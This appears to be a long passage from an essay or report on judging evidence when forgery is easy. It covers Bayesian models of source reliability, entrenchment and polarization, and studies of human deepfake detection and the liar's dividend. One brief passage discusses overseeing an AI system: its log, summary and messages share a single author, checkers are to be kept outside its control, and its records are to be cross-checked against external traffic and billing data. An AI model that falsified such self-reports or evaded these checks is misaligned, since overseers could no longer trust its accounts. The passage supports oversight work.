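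A forger belongs in the bottom row, because he supplies the desired record whatever the truth is. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, argued for treating unreliable sources as biased in this way, and found that a new source then provides stronger evidence than another report from an old one. But Claveau and Grenier note that in his model, which allows for partial independence, variety can fail to help when the sources are very likely to be unreliable. Bias can also be partial, as in the drug trials that Osimani and Landes consider in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, where sponsors want a good result but don't always get one. The choice between repeating the trial and varying it then depends only on which kind, sponsored or unsponsored, has the higher likelihood ratio.

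Asking the same source a new question can even weaken the case when the answer supports it. Suppose an informant has a 50% chance of being reliable, and says yes 90% of the time if unreliable. A judge thinks it 50% likely that a warehouse is hiding stolen goods. The judge asks the informant whether there are deliveries at night, and then whether the windows are newly painted. The informant says yes both times. Each sign independently has a 30% chance of appearing if the suspicion is right and a 5% chance if it is wrong. The first yes raises the probability that the goods are there to 56%, but the second lowers it to 53%. Both signs together would be rare even if the goods were there, so the second yes makes the informant look more like someone who says yes to everything.

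This also limits what a judge can conclude from a coherent story, because a forger can make his records agree with each other. Bovens and Hartmann's *Solving the Riddle of Coherence* treats coherence as raising confidence when the information comes from independent and partly reliable sources. Poston's *Coherence & Confirmation* (2021) discusses a group of theorems usually taken to mean that agreement adds nothing unless each report already supports the claim on its own. The multiplication rule gives the same answer in the simplest case, since any number of ones multiplied together is still one.

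### What makes sources independent in practice?

Hudson (2026), in *Convergence Arguments in the Philosophy of Science*, rejects all arguments from independent agreement. He objects that a scientist could repeat one experiment with trivial changes, count each run as independent, and gather as much support as she wanted. But trivial repeats usually aren't independent in the sense the rule requires. If a thermometer read too high yesterday because of a fault, it will probably read too high today, whatever the temperature is. Hudson is still right that the remedy is to compare procedures with few elements in common.

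Records from different kinds of equipment are less likely to share a fault. Two cameras with the same defective clock can agree on the wrong time, but a camera and a ticket barrier probably won't. Witnesses with different interests are also less likely to share a motive to deceive. If a landlord and a tenant who are suing each other both say that the boiler broke in March, it is hard to think of one forger who would want both statements.

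The hardest thing to establish is that the records have no shared author. A thousand reposts of a clip count as one record, as do forty newspaper stories taken from one agency report. Copies can protect a record from loss, which is why Laplace valued printing, but they add no evidence that the original was true. An AI system's log, its summary of the log and its message to the user also have a single author. Kamitani and Shirakawa advise keeping any checker outside the generator's control, and warn that one language model grading another may miss the same errors.

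A separately controlled source helps far more than extra copies do. Suppose a second set of records supports the one-in-a-million claim, and that if the claim is false, there is again a 1 in 1,000 chance that somebody forged the set, independent of whether the first was forged. The ceiling rises from 1,000 to a million, and the claim can reach about 50%. A third such set could take it to 99.9%. An overseer might compare the system's log with the network provider's traffic records and the bill from the company that rented out the computers.

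## Does judging by prior belief lock that belief in?

Separate sources can overcome a low prior, but only if the judge gives them weight. Otherwise the result is *entrenchment*, in which people keep a belief because they use it to dismiss the evidence against it as false.

### Ice and falling stones

Before Hume wrote about an Indian prince who refused to believe in frost, John Locke told a similar story about the king of Siam. A Dutch ambassador told the king that water in the Netherlands sometimes froze hard enough in winter to bear an elephant. The king replied that he had believed the ambassador's other strange stories because the man seemed honest, but that he was now sure the ambassador was lying. The king rejected the report and also lost his earlier trust in the ambassador.

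Hume added the prince to his essay in 1750. He wrote that the prince "reasoned justly" in rejecting the first reports, and that only very strong testimony could have won him over. In a later note he explained that no Indian could know from experience what water did in a cold climate. The example was awkward for Hume because, as Millican observes, it suggests that his argument would stop people from ever accepting testimony about surprising new phenomena, which would make scientific progress impossible.

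Earman's charge that Hume gave breaches of natural law a probability of zero applies here too, since a prince who gave ice a prior probability of zero could never learn from anyone that it exists. Saying that he had no experience of cold climates doesn't help, because every induction goes beyond what someone has observed. Earman thinks the prince did have a reason to give ice some chance, because he must have seen vapour condense and molten metal harden as they cooled.

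The prince's caution looks sensible if his prior was above zero. Suppose he gave the existence of ice a probability of 1 in 10,000, and each traveller's report was 90 times as likely if ice existed as if it didn't. If the reports were independent, the first would raise the probability to 0.9%, the second to 45% and the third to 99%, so he could reasonably disbelieve the first traveller and believe the third.

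The scientists who doubted that stones fall from the sky also had reasons. They knew of nothing in the sky that could drop a stone, and country people had long believed that thunder made such stones. After villagers at Lucé in France reported a fall in 1768, three members of the Academy of Sciences, including the chemist Antoine Lavoisier, analysed the stone. They concluded that lightning had struck an ordinary rock containing pyrite. This was defensible for a single stone but became harder to defend as similar reports accumulated. In 1794 the physicist Ernst Chladni collected accounts from different countries and centuries and argued that the falls were real. In 1802 the chemist Edward Howard found that stones from England, Italy, India and Bohemia resembled one another and contained nickel.

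Then, in April 1803, about 3,000 stones fell around L'Aigle in Normandy. The physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot questioned people in separate villages and mapped where the stones lay. His report ended most of the remaining doubt in France. Howard's and Biot's evidence could persuade people who did not trust villagers, because a villager could invent a story about a falling stone but couldn't have put nickel in the stone or made it match one from India.

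### Two people and one source

A small model shows how far a careful person can go in doubting an unwelcome source. A believer gives a claim H a probability of 90%, and a doubter gives it 10%. Both think a source is equally likely to be truthful or to be a forger who says "not H" whatever the facts. The source says "not H".

The report rules out one of the four initial possibilities, because a truthful source would not deny a true claim. The other three keep their relative probabilities.

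| Possibility | Believer before | Believer after | Doubter before | Doubter after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H is true, source is truthful | 45% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| H is true, source is a forger | 45% | 82% | 5% | 5% |
| H is false, source is truthful | 5% | 9% | 45% | 47% |
| H is false, source is a forger | 5% | 9% | 45% | 47% |

The believer's confidence in H falls from 90% to 82%, and the doubter's falls from 10% to 5%. The source was certain to say "not H" if H was false and had a 50% chance of saying it if H was true, so its report has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of "not H" and halves the odds of H for both people.

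But they now disagree about the source. The believer's trust in it has dropped from 50% to 9%, while the doubter's has barely changed, at 47%. This disagreement can spread to other subjects. Suppose the source also denies a second, unrelated claim, which both had thought 50% likely and which a forger would deny too. The believer now thinks that claim is 48% likely, and the doubter thinks it is 34% likely.

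Repeating the first report changes nothing. A truthful source and a forger would both certainly say "not H" again, so the believer stays at 82% even after a hundred repetitions. As with one forger behind many witnesses, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the chance of a forger. The believer started with odds of 9 to 1, so they will drop below 50% only if that chance is below 1 in 9.

A careless source behaves very differently. Suppose that the source, if it isn't truthful, answers at random each time, like someone tossing a coin.

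| Times the source says "not H" | Believer's probability for H | Doubter's probability for H | Believer's trust in the source | Doubter's trust in the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 75% | 4% | 17% | 64% |
| 5 | 21% | 0.3% | 76% | 97% |
| 10 | 0.9% | 0.01% | 99% | 99.9% |

The believer's trust in the source falls at first, then recovers as the answers stay consistent, because a source that answers at random would soon contradict itself. After ten consistent answers, the two people agree about both the claim and the source. Repetition can therefore overcome a strong prior when the main worry is honest error, but not when it is a determined forger. As forgery gets easier, people's situation becomes less like the one in the second table and more like the one in the first.

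*Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) treats both kinds of unreliable source as settings of Bovens and Hartmann's model. This forger never says yes, while the coin-tosser says yes half the time.

### Using the prior twice

The believer can reasonably suspect the source because it denied H. That suspicion and the fall to 82% both come from a single calculation, in which the 90% prior appears once. If the believer then treats the suspicion as separate evidence and uses it to dismiss the report, they count the prior twice.

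Suppose ten separately controlled sources all say "not H", and each had an even chance of being a forger. Here are three ways the believer might respond.

| Response to each report | Probability of H after 1 report | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of H | 82% | 53% | 0.9% |
| Call the report a forgery and ignore it | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Call it a forgery and double the odds of H | 95% | 99% | 99.99% |

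Only the top row is correct. The second response discards a little evidence each time it rounds a 91% chance that a source is a forger up to certainty, and eventually it has discarded enough to have reversed the belief. Each step feels reasonable because a believer who is still at 90% will find each new source 91% likely to be a forger.

The third response usually comes with an argument, such as "they wouldn't bother to fake evidence against H unless it were true". This argument can be sound when something other than the report's content exposes the forgery. For example, if the police find that a suspect paid someone to make a false receipt, the receipt counts against him. A believer who has only the denial can't argue this way. Even if forgers were at work half the time when H is true and a quarter of the time when it is false, a denial from one of these sources would still halve the odds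 of H.

A subtler double use happens when people update after each message and remember only the resulting probabilities. In the two-person model, the first denial makes the truth of H and the honesty of the source depend on each other. If H is true, the source must be a forger, but if H is false, the source is as likely to be truthful as not. Someone who remembers only "82% for H, 9% for the source" has lost that connection. If the believer treats the two numbers as unrelated and works through five identical denials one by one, trust in the source falls to about 1 in 7,000 instead of staying at 9%. The same mistake lowers the doubter's probability for H to 0.5% instead of leaving it at 5%. The two people end up further apart even though the denials after the first gave them no new information.

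Merdes and colleagues explain that this is hard to avoid because the correct method is to return to the original priors after every message and weigh all the messages together, which few people could do in practice. Under that method, the original level of trust also continues to matter, however many reports come in. They conclude that neither method is a satisfactory way to learn whom to trust.

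### When the same evidence pushes people apart

In the two-person model, the believer's and the doubter's beliefs shift in the same direction, but psychologists have often found people's beliefs shifting in opposite directions. In a 1979 experiment, Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two invented studies, one suggesting that it deters crime and one that it doesn't. Afterwards the supporters believed in deterrence more strongly and the opponents less strongly.

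Many psychologists took this *belief polarization* to be plainly irrational. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, asked when the beliefs of careful Bayesians could polarize too. They assumed that both people agree on which factors matter and how those factors produce the evidence, and differ only in their priors. If their priors affect what evidence they expect only through the disputed claim, both people must shift their beliefs in the same direction. But their beliefs can move apart if another factor also influences the evidence and they disagree about that factor.

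For the death penalty, the further factor might be what most experts believe. Suppose studies usually come out right when most experts are right, but researchers' bias makes them equally likely to favour either side when most experts are wrong. Alice thinks it 80% likely that the penalty deters crime, and 80% likely that most experts think it doesn't. Bob holds the opposite view on both points. Each therefore has a reason to attribute the unwelcome study to bias, and with the numbers Jern and colleagues chose, reading one study on each side raises Alice's belief in deterrence from 80% to 88% and lowers Bob's from 20% to 12%.

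Jern and colleagues say only that the people in the experiment may have reasoned like this, since the results can't rule it out. When they tried random probabilities in the kinds of model that allow divergence, divergence occurred in about 5% to 12% of trials, so it is possible but not typical. Henderson and Gebharter (2021), in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*, argue that beliefs can also diverge when people's views about the claim don't affect how they process the evidence.

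Trust in the source can play the same role as Alice's view of the experts. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (2018) reports experiments in which people rated a source as more reliable after it said something they expected. When an unreliable source made a claim, people believed the claim less than they had before hearing it. This makes sense only if they thought the source was worse than random, so its claims were evidence for the opposite.

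Olsson (2020), in *Why Bayesian Agents Polarize*, simulates two people who reason this way. Mary thinks a claim is 75% likely to be true, and John thinks it is 25% likely. Both think a source is, on average, no more reliable than a coin flip, though it may lean somewhat towards truth or falsehood. The source repeatedly reports that the claim is true. After 20 rounds, Mary is almost certain that the claim is true, and John is almost certain that it is false.

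The divergence starts with trust. The first message leaves both beliefs unchanged, but Mary's trust in the source rises to 51% because it agreed with her, and John's falls to 49%. When the message is repeated, Mary's belief rises to 75.7% because she now slightly trusts the source, while John's falls to 24.3% because he slightly distrusts it. This gap then causes further divergence.

Olsson takes this as evidence that polarization can be rational, but John and Mary are using their priors twice. Let $x$ be the probability that the source tells the truth on any one occasion. It will affirm the claim $n$ times with probability $x^n$ if the claim is true and $(1-x)^n$ if it is false. Since John and Mary don't know $x$, they have to average over its possible values. They think a lean towards truth exactly as likely as an equal lean towards falsehood, so the two averages are the same:

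$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{\text{average of } x^n}{\text{average of } (1-x)^n} = 1.$$

Mary should stay at 75% and John at 25%, however often the source repeats itself. Updating one message at a time would also, oddly, strengthen Mary's belief whatever the source repeated. If it had denied the claim 20 times, she would have decided that it was a liar and become just as certain that the claim was true.

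Another of Olsson's cases is sounder. If Mary's trust in the source starts at 54% and John's at 46%, a single message moves her belief in the claim from 75% to 78% and his from 25% to 22%. They have used their priors only once, and they diverge because they already disagreed about the source, as Alice and Bob disagreed about the experts.

Different starting levels of trust may also explain why whole groups polarize. Olsson discusses a study by Pallavicini, Hallsson and Kappel, who ran the same kind of simulation for 285 types of group. All of them polarized to some degree, and groups still polarized, though more slowly, when nobody's trust could change. Pallavicini and her colleagues attributed the polarization to agents not doubting themselves when others disagreed. Olsson replies that groups polarize even when their members do no research of their own, in which case doubting that research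 would make no difference. He thinks groups polarize because agents judge a source by whether they expected its message and allow that the source might be systematically wrong.

### Does more information bring agreement?

In *Knowledge through social networks*, Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024) tested whether people who keep learning eventually agree. They simulated people who all started undecided about a claim and received evidence over 50 rounds that was right between 55% and 75% of the time. Some judged each source by how well its message fitted their current belief. Others assumed that every source was right 66% of the time and never revised that figure.

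Hahn and colleagues called a group polarized if at least one member was more than 99.9% sure that the claim was true and at least one was equally sure that it was false. When people did not talk to each other, groups with fixed trust in their sources never polarized, but some groups that judged sources by their messages did. Talking made polarization more common in both kinds of group, and it was worst in large networks where people judged sources by their messages. Adjusting trust did little for accuracy, since people with fixed trust ended up about as close to the truth on average.

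Von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, followed similar groups round by round. Those who adjusted their trust moved towards the truth faster at first. But when the evidence was right only 66% of the time, those with fixed trust overtook them, because some of the fast learners had settled on the wrong answer and were reading contrary reports as support for it. Von Sydow and colleagues infer that a person who neither talks to others nor adjusts trust would outperform everyone in the very long run, provided the evidence is right more often than wrong. That person would learn slowly but would never start treating contrary reports as support for a wrong answer.

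Mathematicians have proved that people with different priors will end up agreeing if they see enough evidence and know how often it is right. But Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) showed in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* that even a vanishingly small uncertainty about how the evidence arises can leave people with substantially different beliefs after infinite evidence.

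For example, suppose that in the long run two-thirds of a source's messages say "not H". Either H is false and the source is right two-thirds of the time, or H is true and the source is wrong two-thirds of the time. Both explanations predict the same messages, so further messages can't show which is true. If people think sources that are usually wrong in this way are 99 times rarer than sources that are usually right, the whole stream has a likelihood ratio of 99 against H. Someone who began 50% confident in H ends at 1%, while someone who began at 99.9% ends at 91%, and further messages from the source won't change either person's belief.

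People could escape this if they had a separate way to check the source, but often they have only their own judgement. Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024), in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, model people who never learn the truth about any of the issues and who rate news sources by comparing them with their own reasoning, which they wrongly believe to be unbiased.

In this model, a small bias can do a lot of harm when people's own reasoning is weak. Suppose a reader's conclusions have a correlation of only 0.1 with the truth. Even a perfect newspaper would have a correlation of only 0.1 with her conclusions, so she learns to treat 0.1 as the mark of an excellent newspaper. If she is also slightly biased, so that her conclusions have a correlation of 0.05 with one party's line, a newspaper that just prints that line will match her conclusions half as well as the perfect one.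 She will think it fairly accurate, although it contains no information. If her bias were 0.1, she couldn't tell the two newspapers apart.

Gentzkow and colleagues find that such readers may trust a biased source on their own side more than an accurate neutral one, and may also become overconfident in their own reasoning. Reading widely may not help and can make matters worse, because they judge every source by the same faulty standard. For records that anyone can fake, the corresponding standard is whether a record "looks right", which partly means whether it shows what the viewer expected.

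### Can people polarize rationally?

The philosopher Thomas Kelly defended some polarization in a 2008 paper that Olsson draws on. He argued that two people who read the same studies may end up with different evidence, because people look harder for flaws in a study they dislike, and any flaw they find becomes part of their evidence. If a supporter of the death penalty notices that a study she dislikes compared two very different states, she is right to give it less weight, and an opponent who didn't look for that flaw may also be right to give it more.

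This justifies the conclusion each person draws from what they have noticed, but it is a weaker justification for how they came to notice it. Someone who knows she checked only the unwelcome study should expect the other one to contain flaws she hasn't found, and should trust it less than it seems to deserve. This matters more now that forgery is easy, because anyone who looks hard enough at a genuine video can find something suspicious, such as a strange shadow.

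There is also a general test for this kind of lopsidedness. Dorst points out in *Rational Polarization* that, under standard Bayesian assumptions, a person's present belief must equal the average of the beliefs they rationally expect to hold later, so they cannot expect the next batch of evidence to make them more confident.

The correct calculation in the two-person model passes this test. Before the source speaks, the believer sees a 55% chance that it will say "not H", which would lower the probability of H to 82%. There is a 45% chance that it will say "H", which would raise the probability to 100%, because only a truthful source would say that. The weighted average is 90%, the same as the believer's starting probability. If the believer instead plans to accept "H" but dismiss "not H" as a forgery and stay at 90%, the average is 94.5%. Deciding to listen would then be a reason for more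 confidence before the source had said anything, which can't be right.

Dorst himself rejects the standard assumptions and argues that people can sometimes polarize rationally even when they can predict it. Begby, in *From Belief Polarization to Echo Chambers*, also denies that polarization requires irrational individuals, though he grants that the echo chambers it produces are often bad for the group. They may be right about many ordinary disagreements. But someone judging records who can predict which way every future record will shift their belief has little reason to look at any of them.

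### Loosening an entrenched belief

The easiest safeguard is never to give a disputed claim, or a belief about a source, a prior of exactly zero or one. If the believer were certain that the source was a forger, its report of "not H" would have a likelihood ratio of 1, and the believer would stay at 90% despite never having been certain of H itself. People seldom say they are that certain about a source, but dismissing its evidence as "obviously fake" has the same effect. A small probability allows later evidence to change the belief, although that evidence may have to be very strong. When Merdes and colleagues gave their simulated agents extreme but accurate priors, the agents who adjusted their trust virtually ignored the ten reports they received.

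A judge can do more by deciding how reliable the source is before learning what it says. The best way to do this, which Hahn and colleagues describe, is to compare the source's earlier claims with what turned out to be true, as the makers of a pregnancy test do before selling it. If such a history convinced both people in the model that the source was 95% likely to be truthful, its denial would lower the believer's confidence from 90% to 31%, rather than to 82%. If a source has no such history, someone who doesn't know which side a video supports could still check where it came from and whether anyone altered it.

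A source's past accuracy is a limited guide to whether to trust it now. A source can be accurate about routine matters for years and then forge a record when it stands to gain. For one-off questions, such as who committed a particular murder, there may be no similar cases to compare. Fixing trust at a guessed value is also risky. In simulations by Merdes and colleagues, agents who began by trusting a source that was usually wrong were misled whether or not they could adjust their trust.

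A judge can also keep a list of the reports they have rejected. When the believer hears ten denials from separately controlled sources, they would judge each one alone 91% likely to come from a forger, but the chance that all ten do is below 1%. If H were true, about half of the ten sources should have been truthful and confirmed it, and ten forgers in a row would be a 1 in 1,024 coincidence. A judge who forgets each report after rejecting it will never notice that coincidence. Chladni's collection of old reports served as such a list, because it put together stories that were easy to dismiss one at a time but formed a pattern that needed an explanation.

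The list should count sources rather than copies, or one forger could quickly fill it. It should also include the reports that the judge accepted and note how carefully the judge checked them. If the judge examined every unwelcome record for signs of editing but accepted the others without checking, the number of fakes found on each side is weak evidence of who is faking.

Finally, people can choose a test before they know its result. The believer and the doubter might agree on what each would expect a bank's own records to show if H were true, and how much either result should change their confidence. If they also agree in advance that nobody could easily fake the result, it is much harder for either of them to call it fake later. The result has to be one that neither a forger nor the two people can control, as the villagers could not control the nickel in Howard's stones. The test also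 has to be able to come out either way. If the believer can't name any result that would lower their confidence, more records won't settle the disagreement.

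## How do people judge when they know that fakes are common?

A judge who knows that fakes are common should look for signs that distinguish fakes from genuine records, and should ask for stronger evidence the more common fakes are. Experiments suggest that people are poor at spotting current fakes and rarely work out for themselves how many they are seeing.

### Can people tell fakes from genuine records?

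*As good as chance* (Diel and colleagues, 2024) pooled 56 papers in which 86,155 people tried to tell deepfakes from genuine material. They were right 55.5% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The average was 62% for audio, 57% for video, 53% for images and 52% for text, but results varied so much between studies that none of these figures was reliably better than guessing. The latest meta-analysis, *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026), covers only still pictures of faces. Its 13,197 participants were right 56.1% of the time, which was reliably better than guessing but of little practical use. Someone who is right 56% of the time about both fakes and genuine pictures gives verdicts with a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3.

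Fakes have also improved since many of these studies. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, tested seven video generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. About 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, watched muted five-second clips, half of them fake. They correctly identified 76% of the genuine clips from the new set but only 52.6% of the fakes. They did much better on two comparison sets, which mostly contained real footage with a swapped or animated face.

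In a smaller test by Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026), reported in *Synthetic Realities*, 87 people judged 18 real clips and 18 generated ones. They were right 60% of the time overall, but they caught only 43% of the clips generated from written prompts. The table shows how strong a viewer's verdict of "genuine" is as evidence in each test.

| Fakes in the test | Genuine clips judged genuine | Fakes judged genuine | Likelihood ratio of the verdict "genuine" |
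|---|---|---|---|
| Celeb-DF++, swapped or animated faces | 75.5% | 25.5% | 3.0 |
| DeepSpeak, faked faces and speech | 72.8% | 30.2% | 2.4 |
| DF26, all seven generators | 76.0% | 47.4% | 1.6 |
| DF26, hardest generator and setting | 76.0% | 74.8% | 1.02 |
| Sarfraz and colleagues, clips made from text | 64% | 57% | 1.1 |

The third column is the passing probability from the forging model. Viewers recognised genuine clips about equally well in the first three rows, so nearly all the loss comes from viewers accepting more fakes. In the fourth row, viewers accepted fakes about as often as real footage, so their judgment gave almost no evidence of whether a clip was real.

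The software had made those fake clips by animating a real photograph. Sarfraz and colleagues found that this kind of fake was the easiest to catch, at 79%. The two tests used different generators and subjects, and together their results suggest that AI video has no single probability of passing as real.

People were better at telling real political speeches from fake ones when they could hear the speaker. *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) reports five sets of preregistered experiments with 2,215 participants. In the first, 501 people judged real and invented speeches by Donald Trump and Joe Biden. They were right 57% of the time from a transcript, 64% from silent video, 81% from sound alone and 86% from video with sound. The voice gave many fakes away, but that may not last. In the second experiment,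 people caught 83% of the deepfakes that used an actor's voice but only 72% of those that used a voice cloned with 2023 software.

Photographs submitted in small disputes are also hard to judge. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, showed 136 members of the public pictures of things like damaged goods, dented cars and receipts. Participants were right 64.8% of the time overall, but did no better than chance on images from the two strongest generators. Four AI models judged the same pictures and never called a genuine one fake, but they caught only 5.9% of the fakes from one of those two generators. For that generator, a model's verdict of "fake" was therefore strong evidence, while a verdict of "genuine" was almost no evidence (a likelihood ratio of about 1.06). The four models also tended to miss the same fakes, so asking a second model would add little. People's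 mistakes were largely unrelated to the models', so a person would be a better second opinion.

People also overrate their ability. Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling the Mind Twice*, found that 110 participants' confidence was about 12 percentage points higher than their accuracy. *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026) links this overconfidence to a greater willingness to share videos.

### Do people adjust to how common fakes are?

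How many fakes a viewer catches depends on how well she can tell them from the real thing and how suspicious she must be before she calls something fake. Learning that fakes are common can't make her better at telling the two apart, but it should make her call things fake with less suspicion.

In their third experiment, Groh and colleagues showed 1,006 people 20 political speeches each. Some people saw four fabricated speeches, and the others saw 16. Nobody learned the proportion or whether their answers were right. Overall accuracy was about the same in both groups, so the paper reports that the proportion of fakes made no significant difference to discernment. But the group that saw more fakes was less likely to call any given speech fake, when it should have been more likely. Its members were 7.2 percentage points more accurate on real speeches and 5.8 points less accurate on fakes.

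One explanation is that people assume a roughly even mix and divide their answers to match. If 16 of 20 speeches are fake and a viewer expects about ten, she will call some obvious fakes real. The volunteers in *DF26*, who didn't know the mix, also called about half the clips real. Half of the clips were real, so the volunteers may have either sensed the mix or assumed it.

Participants lost a lot of accuracy by not knowing how common the fakes were. Someone who always answered "real" in one group, or always answered "fake" in the other, would have been right 80% of the time. Participants averaged 74% even on video with sound, and 58% on transcripts. This was not necessarily irrational, because without feedback they could only estimate how many fakes there were by using the same judgment that was failing to detect them.

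People do adjust to how common fakes are when they get feedback. In *Effects of Browsing Conditions and Visual Alert Design on Human Susceptibility to Deepfakes*, Josephs, Fosco and Oliva (2024) told viewers after every clip whether they had been right. One group caught 73.3% of the fakes when half the clips were fake, and a separate group caught 54.8% when only a fifth were. The second group could tell real clips from fake ones about as well, but needed more obvious signs before calling a clip fake.

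Catching fewer fakes was the right response, because when fakes are rare, most suspicious-looking clips are genuine. On a standard model of such judgments, viewers this good at telling fakes from genuine clips should have caught only about a third of the fakes if they wanted to make as few mistakes as possible. They adjusted about half as much as they should have. The same forgery is therefore more likely to pass when people have been watching mostly genuine clips.

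Telling people what proportion of items are fake may not be enough to correct their judgment. In *Unmasking Illusions* (2024), viewers knew that half the videos were fake and still tended to judge them real. Seeing more fakes can also change people's attitudes without making them better judges. *Exposure to Higher Rates of False News Erodes Media Trust and Fuels Overconfidence* (Altay, Lyons and Modirrousta-Galian, 2024) varied the share of false headlines from 17% to 83% in two experiments with 2,735 Americans. Those who saw a higher share of false headlines came to trust the news less and became overconfident in their own judgment.

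### Do warnings sharpen judgment or only spread doubt?

A warning helps if it raises suspicion of fakes more than suspicion of genuine records. General warnings mostly don't seem to do this.

In a 2020 experiment by Vaccari and Chadwick, people who watched a deepfake of Barack Obama were more likely to feel uncertain than to be misled. Altay and Acerbi (2023) cite Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) as finding that alarming messages about deepfakes made people more sceptical of true and fake videos alike. In an experiment by Lewis and colleagues, described in PsyPost's *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes even with prior warnings*, 78.4% of the people who were warned still failed to identify the fake. Participants were more likely to pick a genuine video as the fake than to pick the actual fake.

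Groh and colleagues' fifth experiment measured both effects. They asked 200 people what came to mind after each clip or transcript, without mentioning fakes, and counted how often they voiced suspicion. Some participants first saw an obvious deepfake, in which a man's face and glasses changed shape. This increased suspicion of later fakes by 7.4 percentage points, which just missed statistical significance, and suspicion of genuine material by 6.3 points. Since people had rarely doubted the genuine material to begin with, suspicion of it rose proportionately more.

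When people are suspicious of records in general, they also tend to doubt the wrong ones. In *Is Seeing Believing?*, Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026) added a faint ghost image to a genuine educational video, and viewers found the video less credible. Flaws from deepfake software had a similar effect in another of their experiments. Viewers who judge by such flaws will doubt genuine recordings of poor quality and trust well-made fakes.

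Help works better when it is specific to the record. Josephs and colleagues tested software that finds the flaws in a fake and exaggerates them until the face ripples. Detection rose from 73.3% to 95.1%, and stayed above 92% when viewers were distracted or the clips were short. In *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024), 204 people were very good at telling labelled deepfakes of President Biden from real videos of him, though they tended to call real ones fake. Both methods work only if a person or program has already identified the fake.

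Practice helps a little. Hashmi and colleagues' participants improved from 63.3% to 68.0% when they judged a set of older fakes again after feedback. Diel and colleagues found an average accuracy of 65% in studies that tried to help people through training, AI support or exaggerating the fakes' flaws. Training people to spot flaws will stop working once the flaws are no longer visible, as in the hardest part of *DF26*.

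### The liar's dividend

Once people know that convincing deepfakes exist, a person can benefit by claiming that real evidence against them is fake. According to *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the *liar's dividend*. In 2017 Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, dismissed images of police violence in Catalonia as "fake photos", and an American mayor, Jim Fouts, called recordings of his offensive remarks "phony, engineered tapes" although experts had confirmed that they were authentic.

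*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* measures the dividend as the probability viewers assign to a genuine recording being fake. If they think one such recording in ten is fake, they give a 10% chance that the politician's recording is fake before he says anything.

His denial should add very little to that. By the odds rule, a claim of forgery is evidence of innocence only to the extent that innocent people make it more often than guilty people do. Suppose a voter thinks a scandal is 80% likely to be true, and that nine in ten innocent politicians would claim forgery but only six in ten guilty ones would. The denial should lower the probability to 73%. If guilty politicians learn to claim forgery as often as innocent ones, the probability should stay at 80%.

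*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five preregistered survey experiments in which more than 15,000 American adults learned about real scandals involving four politicians. About 11,800 read a written report and about 3,500 watched a video. Some then read a statement in which the politician falsely dismissed the story as misinformation. In one version, the politician stressed that nobody can know what is true any more, and in another, the politician blamed political opponents and called on supporters to rally.

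Both kinds of statement raised support for the politician when they responded to written reports. They worked better than silence or an apology, and at least as well as a plain denial. They mostly failed against video, although blaming opponents helped in one experiment. In a further test, a fact-check could eliminate the gain in support.

Schiff and colleagues expected the tactic to work by making people doubt the scandal, but their measures of belief gave mixed results, and trust in the media generally didn't fall. Some voters seem to have supported the politician more without believing the story less. If so, better evidence would not remove that part of the dividend, because these voters' support did not depend on the evidence.

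The result for video is reassuring but may be out of date. The paper was finished by December 2023, when few viewers had seen a convincing video made entirely by software. Written reports were already easy to invent, and voters were more willing to doubt them. If voters trusted video because they thought it was hard to fake, that trust should weaken as they learn that it isn't.

### Do people call a record fake because it offends their politics?

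The evidence on this question is weaker than one might expect. Schiff and colleagues found that falsely calling a story misinformation helped politicians across partisan groups. EGAP's *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability* notes that this included voters from outside the politician's own party.

The study of labelled Biden deepfakes tested for the effect directly. Party, ideology and opinion of Biden made no significant difference to how well people told real from fake. Their opinion of him did seem to affect how readily they said "fake", and a conventional test found this significant. But the study also reports a Bayes factor, or likelihood ratio, of 0.59, which means the results were slightly more probable if opinion of Biden made no difference than if it did. With about 200 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

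It is also hard to tell whether people judge a clip by their political wishes or by an honest prior, meaning what they already expected. In Groh and colleagues' second experiment, the real video that the most people mistook for a fake showed Barack Obama, caught on an open microphone, talking to Dmitry Medvedev, then Russia's president. The fake that the most people mistook for real showed Donald Trump speaking of his phenomenal respect for women. Viewers may have doubted the first because it was surprising and believed the second because it sounded like Trump. If so, they used their priors properly, even though they were wrong both times. People who dislike a politician usually also expect worse of him, so they may accept a damaging clip for either reason. To separate the two, an experiment would need to measure what people expected before they saw the clip. Even an honest prior can become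 entrenched if people use it twice.

### Does a fake keep its influence after people know it is fake?

When a judge learns that a record is forged, their belief should usually return to what it was before they saw the record, as with the forged tape of collusion. Human memory may make this difficult. Research reviewed by Groh and colleagues found that photographs can make a claim feel true even when they prove nothing, and that this feeling can lead people to believe things they once knew were false.

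Little of this research concerns deepfakes. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* (Ching, Twomey and colleagues, 2025) searched 2,004 papers and found only 22 that tested how deepfakes affect beliefs, memories or behaviour. In one experiment that Groh and colleagues cite, people who watched a deepfake were no more likely to report false memories than people who read the same false story. Video may therefore be no more likely than text to create false memories, though both can do so.

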